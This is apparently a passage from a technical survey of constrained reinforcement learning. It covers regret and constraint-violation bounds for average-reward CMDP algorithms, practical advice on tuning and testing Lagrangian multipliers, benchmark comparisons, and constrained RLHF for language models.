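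The proof compares the polytope of all occupancy measures that satisfy the balance equations with the set of occupancy measures that stationary policies can achieve from the given start. The second set lies inside the polytope and includes its whole interior and every corner, so only some boundary points are missing.

An interior point gives a positive share to every action that can recur, so the policy computed from these shares connects all the recurring states into one group. That group has only one stationary distribution, which must be the interior point. A corner corresponds to a deterministic policy with one recurring group, and the agent can travel to that group from any start and stay there.

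For the robot, the polytope is a triangle whose corners correspond to always resting, always working, and moving at every step. The missing points are those on the edge between the resting and working corners, except the corners themselves.

Interior points come arbitrarily close to the missing ones, so the best feasible reward is the same with or without the missing points. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the Lagrangian is linear in the shares and has a maximum at a corner, so the dual function is also the same. Linear programming duality for the polytope therefore still holds without the missing points, which proves the theorem. In the robot's case, the dual function is the larger of $0.5\lambda$ and $1-0.5\lambda$. Its minimum, at $\lambda=1$, is 0.5, the reward that stationary policies approach.

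With more than one limit, the argument requires some slack in the constraints. Suppose a second limit forbids the robot from spending any positive share of its time moving. The linear programme and its dual still give 0.5, but the only feasible stationary policy from the dock is to rest forever, which earns no reward. If some policy satisfies both limits with a margin, interior points can again approach the optimum and the gap closes.

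In a multichain process, there may be no stationary policy that connects all the recurring states, and some long-run behaviors may be impossible from a given starting state. For example, a machine installed in the permanently hot room can never be cool. The balance equations still allow a solution in which the machine is always cool, because they do not include the starting state. It remains unclear whether strong duality over stationary policies holds for these processes.

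### Splitting a continuing task into blocks

In an ergodic process, a learner can estimate a policy's average cost by running it until the starting state no longer matters. When a policy can get stuck in part of the state space, the learner usually uses a finite-horizon approximation instead. It divides the $T$ steps into blocks of $H$ steps and treats each block as an episode that starts where the last one ended. For a stationary policy with the same average from every starting state, the approximation error is at most one span of the bias per block, or $T/H$ spans in total.

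Chen and colleagues used this approximation to develop what they describe as the first provable algorithms for weakly communicating CMDPs. Before each block, the learner solves a linear programme to choose a policy and a set of transition probabilities close to the observed frequencies. The programme maximises reward subject to an expected cost of at most $Hd+\mathrm{sp}_c$, where $\mathrm{sp}_c$ is the span of the best policy's cost bias. The extra $\mathrm{sp}_c$ ensures that the best policy qualifies whatever the starting state. With $H$ of order $T^{1/3}$, regret and signed violation are both $\tilde O(T^{2/3})$.

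The allowance also leads to predictable violations of the cost limit. For the two-speed machine and a million steps, the formula gives 20,000 blocks of 50 steps. The even policy has a cost span of 1, so the learner may add one hot step per block, which raises the limit from 0.2 to 0.22. A learner that knew the machine perfectly would use this allowance and finish 20,000 hot steps over the original limit, with a regret of −25,000.

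Blocks cannot be much longer than this, because the estimated values of two states can differ by as much as $H$, and errors in the transition probabilities then have a larger effect. A second algorithm by Chen and colleagues allows only solutions whose values have a span at most twice that of the best policy. This permits blocks of order $\sqrt T$ and reduces both totals to $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$. However, the restriction makes the planning problem nonconvex, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve it.

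Without a cost limit, optimistic planning keeps the span bounded. If one state looked far more valuable than another, the planner would travel to it, so the difference in value cannot exceed the diameter, which is the longest expected trip between two states by the fastest route. With a limit, the trip may incur too much cost. Chen and colleagues report that Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal overlooked this in two 2021 preprints, and in one claimed that the diameter bounds the span of every stationary policy. In the robot example, the diameter is 1, but the policy with $\varepsilon=0.001$ has a cost span of 499.

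### Replacing the table with features

*Achieving Sub-Linear Regret in Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDP* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2023) replaces the table of states with $m$ known features of each state-action pair, and assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in them. Its efficient algorithm is primal-dual and uses regression to predict the value of the next state, without estimating transition probabilities. The regret and violation are both $\tilde O((mT)^{3/4})$, which improves on Triple-QA's exponent of 5/6 under a weaker assumption. A second, inefficient algorithm achieves $\tilde O(\sqrt{m^3T})$ for both.

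A year later, Aggarwal and colleagues wrote that no model-free method was known to have sublinear regret and violation in weakly communicating CMDPs. They appear to have overlooked the 2023 result, although calling that method "model-free" means little on a small problem. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the regression essentially averages the values of the next states seen so far, which amounts to planning with observed transition frequencies. The approach has an advantage only when $m$ is much smaller than the number of pairs.

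Yu, Baek and Lee improved the efficient rate to $\tilde O(T^{2/3})$ by clipping the values. Before each block of $T^{1/3}$ steps, their learner computes optimistic values backwards from the last step, using the current multiplier. At every step it lowers any value that exceeds the smallest one by more than $2\zeta$, where

$$\zeta=\mathrm{sp}_r+\frac{2}{\delta}\,\mathrm{sp}_c$$

and $\mathrm{sp}_r$ is the span of the best policy's reward bias. The best policy's own values never spread wider than $2\zeta$, so the clipped values remain optimistic. For the two-speed machine, $\zeta$ is 20. In a run of a million steps, clipping limits the spread to 40, while the unclipped values could range up to 2,100.

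Clipping removes the dependence on block length from the estimation error but not from the multiplier updates, where long blocks still limit the rate to $T^{2/3}$. The algorithm must also find the smallest value over all states at every planning step, so its computing time grows with the number of states, even though features are meant to avoid this growth.

### Putting the running violation into the state

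Four months later, Yu, Bae and Lee removed the multiplier altogether. Their method adds the running violation $z$ to the state. It starts at zero and changes by

$$z_{t+1}=z_t+c_t-d,$$

rounded to the nearest multiple of $1/\sqrt T$. The learner then maximises an adjusted reward,

$$\tilde r_t=r_t+\Phi(z_t)-\Phi(z_{t+1}),$$

where $\Phi$ is a Huber potential, a curve that starts as a parabola and continues as a straight line:

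$$\Phi(z)=\begin{cases}0 & z\le 0,\\[2pt] \Lambda z^2/(2W) & 0<z\le W,\\[2pt] \Lambda(z-W/2) & z>W,\end{cases}\qquad \Lambda=\frac2\delta,\quad W=\sqrt T .$$

The slope of $\Phi$ acts as the weight on further cost. It rises in proportion to the running violation and levels off at $\Lambda$. For the two-speed machine and a million steps, $\Lambda=20$ and $W=1{,}000$, so the slope reaches the shadow price of 1.25 when the machine is 62.5 hot steps over the limit. A learner that already knew the machine would run it fast for about 200 steps and then keep the violation near 62.5.

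When we add up the adjusted rewards, each $\Phi(z_{t+1})$ cancels with the same term in the next step. Because $\Phi(0)=0$, only the last one remains:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde r_t=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t-\Phi(z_{T+1}).$$

The enlarged problem has no constraint, so standard optimistic planning with clipped values applies, in blocks of $\sqrt T$ steps. Together with the cancellation, it gives

$$\text{Regret}(T)+\Phi(z_{T+1})\le\tilde O(\sqrt T).$$

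Since $\Phi$ is never negative, this bounds the regret. For the violation, strong duality implies that regret cannot fall much below $-\lambda^*z_{T+1}$, and therefore

$$\Phi(z_{T+1})-\lambda^*z_{T+1}\le\tilde O(\sqrt T).$$

Beyond $W$, the potential rises by $2/\delta$ per unit of violation, while $\lambda^*$ is at most $1/\delta$. The left-hand side therefore grows by at least $1/\delta$ per unit, so the final violation must also be $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$.

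The proof needs both the parabolic and the straight part of the curve. If the parabola continued forever, the penalty weight would have no upper limit, and a single step could change the adjusted reward enormously. If the curve were instead a straight line starting at zero, it would have a sharp corner there. Even the best policy's violation fluctuates by about $\sqrt H$ within a block, and near the corner these fluctuations would cause a loss of about $\Lambda\sqrt H$ per block, or $\Lambda T^{3/4}$ in total. Spreading the bend over a width of $\sqrt T$ reduces the loss to a constant multiple of $\Lambda$ per block.

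The adjusted reward does not make values shift from block to block, unlike a reward with a changing multiplier. The costs are known in advance, so the learner can calculate how $z$ will change and has no extra dynamics to learn.

This is the first efficient algorithm with $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ regret and constraint violation for weakly communicating tabular CMDPs. It solves a problem that Chen and colleagues left open in 2022. With linear features, the same approach is known to give only $\tilde O(T^{2/3})$, because the value at one level of violation depends on the regression weights at many other levels.

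### What the method costs

The method is model-based, since it estimates every transition probability. It also requires $T$, the Slater constant and the spans of the best policy in advance. It is efficient only in the sense that its computing time is polynomial. A direct implementation takes on the order of $S^2A\,T^{5/2}$ arithmetic operations. For the two-speed machine and a million steps, ignoring constants, this is $8\times10^{15}$, or more than two hours at a trillion operations per second. Skipping violation levels that a block cannot reach would reduce the dependence on $T$ to $T^2$. Triple-QA needs only a few operations per step.

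The constants in the proof are also large. With these constants and 95% confidence, the regret bound for the machine takes about two trillion steps to fall below 0.125 per step, which is the loss from always running slow.

A more serious safety concern is that $z$, unlike a multiplier or virtual queue, can become negative. For example, 10,000 slow steps would take $z$ to about −1,000, and the learner could then run the machine fast for more than 3,000 steps without any penalty. The guarantee allows this because it bounds only the signed total. An operator could prevent it by setting negative values of $z$ to zero, but would need a new proof, because the running total would no longer equal the violation.

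This penalty is bounded, unlike the safety budgets that make the reward minus infinity once the agent exceeds them. The learner can still go further over the limit if the reward is high enough.

### An experiment without traps

Yu, Bae and Lee tested the method on a chain of eight states with two actions. In the first six states, the safe action has a cost of 0 and the risky action has a cost of 1. In the last two, every action has a cost of 1. The limit on average cost is 0.3. The risky action gives a reward of 0.4 in the first three states, so an agent that maximizes only reward exceeds the limit. After each action in the first six states, the process usually moves to the next state, but with a probability of about 0.05 it jumps to a final state that gives a reward of 1. Both final states lead back to the start.

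They ran each algorithm ten times for 32,000 steps and compared the new method with four baselines:

| Algorithm | Regret and violation |
|---|---|
| State augmentation | Both grew more slowly than $T$ |
| Clipped primal-dual method of Yu, Baek and Lee | Both higher than with state augmentation |
| Efficient linear programme of Chen and colleagues | Negative regret, violation growing in proportion to $T$ |
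| Efficient algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues | Violation growing in proportion to $T$ |
| Random policy | Included for reference |

The linear programme violated the constraint by about one cost span per block, as expected from its allowance, and its blocks were only seven steps long.

In a second test, the experimenters multiplied each algorithm's exploration bonus by factors from 0.1 to 10 and ran each setting three times. The new method's regret and violation grew more slowly than $T$ for every factor up to 1. Every baseline had linear regret or violation at some setting.

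These results support the design more than the theorem. The learners used bonuses without the constants and logarithmic factors from the proofs, and the experimenters calculated the Slater constant and the spans from the true model. The chain also returns to its start within seven steps under every policy, so it is ergodic, and the experiment does not show how any of these algorithms behaves when a policy can get stuck. A problem like the robot's, with a slightly looser limit or a small chance of moving by accident, would have been a better test.

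### What a model achieves under ergodicity

If every policy keeps visiting every state, model-based methods can combine $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ regret with zero violation. Aggarwal and colleagues analyse an optimistic algorithm that computes a new policy whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. It solves a convex programme over policies and plausible transition probabilities, with the cost limit tightened by a margin of order $\sqrt{\log t/t}$ at step $t$. Its regret is of order

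$$\frac{T_M S}{\delta}\sqrt{AT\log(AT)},$$

plus a smaller term, where $T_M$ is the longest expected time to reach any state under any policy. With probability at least $1-T^{-5/4}$, the signed violation over the whole run is at most zero. The worst-case time $T_M$ is 10 for the two-speed machine but infinite for the robot, because a policy that never moves never reaches the workshop.

The theorem requires a Slater constant above a threshold that shrinks as $T$ grows. With the unspecified constants set to 1, the machine meets this condition after about 1.1 million steps, compared with more than $10^{23}$ for Triple-QA. The regret bound falls below the loss from always running slow after about 100 million steps.

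Posterior sampling draws a model at random from the learner's probability distribution over possible models, rather than using an optimistic one, and solves an ordinary linear programme as if that model were true. Aggarwal and colleagues state the same rates for this version, which takes less computation. Its guarantee is an average over the prior distribution, so the method could fail in a system that the designer had considered very unlikely. In 2024, Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy extended posterior sampling to communicating processes, which are weakly communicating processes without permanently transient states, with bounds of $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ on both totals.

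Chen and colleagues take a third approach for ergodic processes. An earlier optimistic method by Singh, Gupta and Shroff had reached only $\tilde O(T^{2/3})$ because its analysis could not control the span under estimated transitions. The newer algorithm, which does no planning, estimates the current policy's values from separate stretches of experience, combines them with observed transition frequencies, and makes a small change to the policy. The violation stays below a constant because the algorithm tightens the limit slightly and its multiplier very probably never reaches its cap.

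For the machine, that constant is about 60 million hot steps, ignoring numerical and logarithmic factors. If the machine always ran fast, it would take 200 million steps to exceed the limit by that much.

### Comparing the average-reward methods

All the violation bounds in this table are for the signed total. A "Bayesian" bound holds on average over both the runs and the prior. The rates omit logarithmic factors.

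| Method | Assumption | Model-free? | Regret | Violation | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-QA | Ergodic | Yes | $T^{5/6}$ | Zero for large $T$, expected | Yes |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, optimism | Ergodic | No | $\sqrt T$ | Zero for large $T$, high probability | Yes |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, posterior sampling | Ergodic | No | $\sqrt T$ | Zero for large $T$, Bayesian | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, policy optimisation | Ergodic | No | $\sqrt T$ | Constant, high probability | Yes |
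| Ghosh and colleagues, policy-based | Ergodic, linear features | Yes | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$, or zero with tightening, high probability | Yes |
| Bai and colleagues, 2024 | Ergodic | Yes | $T^{4/5}$ plus approximation error | $T^{4/5}$ plus approximation error, expected | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Ergodic | Yes | $\sqrt T$ plus approximation error | $\sqrt T$ plus approximation error, expected | Yes |
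| Singh and colleagues | Unichain, fast mixing | No | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$, expected | Yes |
| Satheesh and Aggarwal | Unichain | Yes | $\sqrt T$ plus approximation error | $\sqrt T$ plus approximation error, expected | Yes |
| Provodin and colleagues | Communicating | No | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$, Bayesian | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, linear programme | Weakly communicating | No | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$, high probability | Yes |
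| Chen and colleagues, span limits | Weakly communicating | No | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$, high probability | No |
| Ghosh and colleagues, primal-dual | Weakly communicating, linear features | Yes, by regression | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{3/4}$, high probability | Yes |
| Ghosh and colleagues, second version | Weakly communicating, linear features | Yes, by regression | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$, high probability | No |
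| Yu, Baek and Lee, clipping | Weakly communicating, linear features | Yes, by regression | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$, high probability | Yes |
| Yu, Bae and Lee, state augmentation | Weakly communicating | No | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$, high probability | Yes |

In the tabular setting, model-free methods have worse regret rates than model-based ones. After a million steps, ignoring constants, regret of order $T^{5/6}$ is a hundred times as large as regret of order $\sqrt T$. Model-free methods also produce no estimated model, which an engineer could use after learning to recompute the policy for a new limit without further trials, estimate the lowest achievable cost before choosing a limit, and check whether a proposed policy has more than one group of recurring states.

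In return, the user saves memory and computation. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the full transition table takes only about 80 megabytes, so memory is rarely a good reason to avoid a model. Computation can be a better reason, because the optimistic programme has all ten million transition probabilities as unknowns each time it computes a policy. Posterior sampling has only 10,000 unknowns, so it is worth trying before giving up the model.

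Model-free methods are necessary when the states are continuous or too numerous to list. If the system is ergodic or unichain, the actor-critic methods apply, but they have approximation errors that more data cannot remove. If a policy can also get stuck in part of the state space, the user needs features in which the dynamics are linear. The best rate for an efficient algorithm is then $T^{2/3}$, and that algorithm still has to search all the states. A designer can sometimes avoid this case by changing the system. For example, a scheduled return to the dock every few hours prevents any policy from leaving the robot in the workshop forever.

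## Training and testing a constrained agent in practice

Engineers rarely use the cautious settings that the proofs require, so evidence that an agent is safe has to come from testing the finished policy.

### A training procedure

1. Train an agent to minimise cost and ignore reward. If its average cost is clearly below the limit, a strictly safe policy exists. On the two-speed machine, this agent learns to always run slow and is hot on 10% of steps, half the limit.
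2. Set a training limit somewhat below the real one.
3. Choose the multiplier's cap, starting value and step size.
4. Train with several random seeds, and log the reward, the cost and the multiplier separately.
5. Freeze the policy exactly as it will run in operation, including any randomness in its actions.
6. Run the frozen policy for a long time on fresh data, and test its average cost against the real limit.

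If the first step finds no safe policy, the limit may be impossible to meet, or the agent may have failed to learn. If a controller already in service has a recorded cost below the limit, then the limit can be met and the agent has failed to learn.

The margin in step 2 has to cover two errors. The final policy may exceed the training limit, and the test can only estimate the policy's cost. On the machine, a training limit of 0.19 lowers the best reward from 0.625 to 0.6125.

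*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the cap on the multiplier by testing fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000. The cap is the largest tested value up to which the mean return stays above 75% of the return without a penalty. On the machine, this rule would set the cap to 1, below the 1.25 needed to enforce the limit, because the best response is to always run fast at multipliers of 0.3 and 1 but always run slow at 3, which earns half as much. The sweep is still useful, but the cap should be no lower than the first tested value that brings the cost within the limit, which is 3 here.

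Step sizes for the multiplier transfer between programs only if the programs measure cost in the same units. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation of the safe-learning library SafePO, gives an example with a cost limit of 25 per episode, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, use a step size of 3 but apply it to the cost per step. For an episode of 1,000 steps, that is 0.003 per unit of episode cost. According to *Lagrangian Methods* in the documentation of OmniSafe, another library, a large starting multiplier or step size can lead to low reward, and a small one can lead to constraint violations.

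The multiplier update should use the measured cost rather than the critic's prediction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) switched to the actual cost of each training episode because the critic's predictions were so biased that the agent could not learn safe policies.

### How long to test

Suppose the frozen policy leaves the machine hot on 19% of test steps. If the steps are independent, the standard error of this share after $n$ steps is $\sqrt{0.19\times0.81/n}$. To conclude with one-sided 95% confidence that the true share is below 0.20, the tester needs a gap of 1.645 standard errors:

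$$n\ \ge\ \Big(\frac{1.645}{0.20-0.19}\Big)^2\times0.19\times0.81\ \approx\ 4{,}200 .$$

At this length, a measured share of 0.19 only just passes the test. A policy whose true share is 0.19 will fail about half the time, because its measured share will be higher by chance. An 80% chance of passing requires about 9,500 steps. Training with a wider margin shortens the test considerably, since a measured share of 0.18 would pass after about 1,000 steps.

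The machine's steps are independent if it chooses its speed without regard to temperature. But in most systems, one unsafe step makes another more likely, so each step adds less information. If correlation multiplies the variance of the average by 20, the test needs 20 times as many steps, or about 83,000.

For a process with two states, the inflation factor is $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the chance that a hot step follows a hot one minus the chance that a hot step follows a cool one. If the machine always runs fast when hot and is hot in 19% of steps, $\rho$ is about 0.38 and the factor is 2.2. A factor of 20 corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.9.

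In a larger system, the tester can estimate the uncertainty from the run itself, for example by splitting 83,000 steps into 40 blocks and treating the block averages as independent measurements. The blocks must be much longer than the mixing time, or neighbouring averages will be correlated and the estimated uncertainty will be too small.

If $n$ independent steps pass without an accident, the accident rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Confirming a limit of one accident in 10,000 steps therefore takes about 30,000 independent steps without an accident.

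Repeated testing can also allow an unsafe policy to pass. If an engineer tests 20 policies whose true cost is exactly at the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes at 95% confidence. The final test should run on data that was not used to choose the policy or adjust the multiplier.

### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and multiplier swing slowly, and the multiplier peaks after the cost does | The multiplier responds only to accumulated violation | Add a term for the current violation |
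| The multiplier jumps between extremes and reward is low | Its step size is too large | Reduce the step size |
| The multiplier keeps rising or stays at its cap | The limit is infeasible, the cap is too low, or the policy class or critic is too weak | Train the same network to minimise cost alone |
| Reward is low and much of the cost budget is unused | The multiplier is stuck too high, or the agent has not learned the task | Check the multiplier log |
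| Cost is within the limit on average over training, but the final policy exceeds it | Safe and unsafe policies alternated | Test the frozen policy |
| Training episodes meet the limit, but a long run does not | Resets hide the long-run cost | Test without resets |

When an agent's cost is well below the limit, the reason is easy to misread. In one CRAX task, a simulated humanoid must walk under a low ceiling with a cost limit of 25 per episode. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard actor-critic method, met the limit even though it ignored the cost, with a reward of 5,230 and a cost of 20. PPO with a learned multiplier earned a reward of only 2,793 at a cost of 6. The multiplier probably wasn't stuck at a high value, because it started at zero and the average cost never exceeded the limit during training, but a log of its values would be needed to confirm this.

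Resets, like discounting, can make a policy's long-run cost look too low, because they give extra weight to the early steps after a safe start. On the two-speed machine, running fast with probability 0.3 meets the limit in ten-step episodes that always start cool, but exceeds it in a long run.

When episodes end early, a low episode cost can hide a high cost per step. In many simulated walking tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls. A robot that incurs a cost of 1 at every step and falls after 20 steps has an episode cost of 20, which is within a limit of 25. To detect this, the engineer can divide the total cost by the total number of steps.

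### Damping the swings with PID control

The usual update sets the multiplier from the sum of past violations, which control engineers call integral control. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, added a proportional and a derivative term. If update $k$ measures a cost of $\hat J_k$ and a violation of $v_k=\hat J_k-d$, the rule is

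$$I_k=\max\{0,\ I_{k-1}+v_k\},\qquad \lambda_k=\max\big\{0,\ K_I I_k+K_P v_k+K_D\max\{0,\hat J_k-\hat J_{k-1}\}\big\}.$$

The gain $K_I$ replaces the old step size. The proportional term, with gain $K_P$, raises the penalty as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it once the cost drops below the limit. The derivative term, with gain $K_D$, adds to the penalty while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still within the limit.

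In the machine example, the proportional term stops the iterates from circling the solution endlessly. With a policy step size of 0.1, $K_I=0.1$ and $K_P=1$, each small swing is about 40% smaller than the one before. At the solution the violation is zero, so the proportional term is also zero and the integral term alone sets the multiplier to 1.25.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move towards goals and incur costs for touching hazards. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the robots range from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. Integral control alone caused swings or overshoot in most environments. They studied four environments most closely, with four runs per setting. In these, adding a proportional term reduced the total excess cost for all values of $K_I$ below 0.1. The derivative term removed the overshoot in one of the harder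 tasks.

The same experiments show that swings in cost do not always mean the multiplier's step size is too large. As Stooke and colleagues raised this step size, $K_I$, the swings became shorter and smaller, then disappeared. In the analysis of the two-speed machine, the policy's and multiplier's step sizes changed together, and the size of the swings stayed the same. Raising only the multiplier's step size corrects the multiplier before the policy has moved far.

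However, the faster multiplier lowered the reward. At $K_I=0.1$, the penalty kept jumping between its extremes, which disrupted learning. With $K_I=0.001$ and a proportional term, the penalty stayed fairly steady and the reward stayed high.

They also made two changes that simplify tuning. Dividing the Lagrangian gradient by $1+\lambda$ prevents a large multiplier from causing huge policy updates. Rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient makes the same gains work for different reward scales. With this rescaling, multiplying all rewards by 10 or 0.1 hardly changed the learning curves.

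Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates how the cost is drifting as the policy changes and compensates for it. Early in training the cost is often far above the limit, and a multiplier that responds to the whole gap at once overshoots. Their controller instead follows a target that starts at the current cost and falls gradually to the limit. The table gives the share of training during which the cost exceeded the limit, for several base algorithms:

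| Base algorithm and task | Integral only | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |
| TD3, CarPush | 81% | 70% | 41% |

ADRC helps in most of these cases, but even in the best result the agent is over the cost limit for a third of training. ADRC also still needs tuning. In a test with PPO on RacecarGoal, raising one gain from 0.01 to 1 increased the share of training spent over the limit from 20% to 70%. None of these controllers is safe enough for training on a real machine if exceeding the limit does lasting damage.

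### What the benchmarks show

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used successor to Safety Gym. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used eight of its tasks to compare ways of setting the multiplier. They trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to map the trade-off between reward and cost. They then picked the best fixed multiplier for each of two cost limits per task and compared it with an integral update and a PID update. They ran each setting with ten seeds, for a total of 2,480 runs.

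No method was consistently best. In the 16 combinations of task and limit, the average cost met the limit 12 times with the integral update and nine times with each of the other two. The PID result is weak evidence about PID control in general, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of gains. In that set, the derivative gain was zero and the integral gain was 350 times smaller than the step size of the integral update.

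Fixed multipliers gave erratic results. In a running task with a cost limit of 400, the best one produced an average cost of 284, with a standard deviation of 428 across seeds. The two-speed machine is just as sensitive to the multiplier near its optimal value of 1.25.

The average cost can also be within the limit when many runs exceed it. In a task where a robot moves in a circle, the integral update had an average cost of 19.9 against a limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 7.7. If the costs follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of runs exceed the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with stricter limits for this reason. A stricter limit helps, and an engineer who will deploy only one policy can also train several, discard the unsafe ones and test the chosen one on fresh data.

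CRAX, a faster benchmark that runs on graphics processors, covers eight tasks at three difficulty levels. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds and a limit of 25 per episode. They counted a method as safe in a task if its final policies had an average cost below 25:

| Method | Handling of cost | Safe, out of 24 | Highest safe reward, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
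| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Learned multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| PPOPID | Multiplier with PID control | 19 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Remaining budget in the state | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows during violations | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between improving reward and reducing cost | 14 | 3 |

The plain learned multiplier was the most reliable method but seldom earned the highest reward. Some failures exceeded the cost limit only slightly, such as PPOPID's average cost of 25.3 in one task. The fixed penalty was safe in seven of eight tasks at the easiest level but in only two at the hardest. A single penalty weight did not suit tasks with different hazards.

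Final scores also don't show violations during training. Tomilin and colleagues looked more closely at four of the methods in a task that limits a humanoid's speed. All four ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training. P3O's excess, averaged over training, was larger than the limit itself. In every task where PPOPID or PPOLag violated the limit, PPOPID violated it less, as expected from its damping.

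The ordinary learning settings affected reward more than the multiplier's step size did. In a task where a robot pushes a block, raising PPOLag's multiplier step size from 3 to 30 lowered the reward from 32 to 24 and kept the cost within 0.2 of the limit. Lowering PPO's clipping parameter, which limits how far each update can move the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward from 25 to 81. Both results come from only three seeds. Across tasks, the 95% confidence interval was about 40% of the mean on either side with three seeds and 22% with five. An engineer would do well to tune the underlying learner before attributing poor results to the multiplier, and to distrust small differences between a few runs.

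These benchmarks test the average-reward theory only indirectly. CRAX episodes last 200 to 2,000 steps, and its PPO-based methods use a discount factor of 0.99, as do the experiments by Spoor and colleagues. The comparisons by Agnihotri and colleagues are an exception because they constrain average cost directly. For a continuing task, the benchmarks are a reasonable guide to which methods are worth trying, but not to the long-run cost of the resulting policy.

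### Constrained training of language models

Developers also use learned multipliers to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its score serves as the reward. A single score has to reflect both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. For example, a detailed answer to a request for help with a crime may help the user and harm others.

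Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two. Raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness independently, and the team trained a reward model on the first set of judgements and a cost model on the second. The cost is positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one. They first formulated the constraint as a cost of at most zero for every response, but this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. They therefore limited the average:

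$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+b\le0 ,$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the response, and $b$ an adjustable margin. A learned multiplier enforces this limit.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, over three rounds. Human raters judged 53.08% of the original model's responses on the evaluation prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. The final model was also more helpful. In a separate comparison, the learned multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed penalty weights. The improvement over the three rounds also had other causes. Each round used new ratings, and from the second round on, the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful responses.

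The average constraint is weaker than the original one. If 90% of responses have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is harmful. Assigning a cost of 1 to harmful responses and 0 to all others would limit the share of harmful responses directly.

The limit also depends on the accuracy of the cost model. On test data, the cost model correctly classified about 96% of responses as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85% in the second and 86% in the third. As with the faulty heat sensor, training can exploit these errors, so human ratings of the final model are better evidence of its safety than the predicted cost.

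*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also process images. It updates the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps the multiplier positive:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\hat J_c ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\hat J_c$ a moving average of the cost relative to the limit. For small steps, the multiplier changes by about $\alpha\lambda_k^2\hat J_c$. The same violation therefore moves a multiplier of 0.1 only a hundredth as far as a multiplier of 1. If a long safe period drives the multiplier close to zero, it will respond slowly when harmful responses return.

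The choice of base algorithm can also weaken the multiplier. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and standardises their scores by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the rewards in a group vary ten times as much as the costs. With a multiplier of 1, cost has only a tenth of the influence of reward if the program combines the two before standardising, but equal influence if it standardises them separately first. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses both versions and favours separate standardisation because changes in the multiplier then affect behaviour more reliably. However, the multiplier no longer applies to cost in its original units, so its value does not carry over from other methods.

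The same approach can limit things other than harm. *LACONIC* (2026) keeps average response length within a budget. The constraint here also applies only to the average, so a developer who needs to prevent very long responses would need a separate cap.

Other methods enforce the constraint differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of a learned multiplier. On the two-speed machine, a fixed penalty on all heat fails, but a penalty of more than 1.25 per unit of average cost above the limit makes the right hot share optimal. However, the learner must know the average cost to apply this penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its response.

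*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes the method closest to the testing procedure for the machine. The method splits the data in two, trains a candidate model on one part, and uses the other to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model. The bound accounts for chance variation in the test data but not for errors in the cost model.

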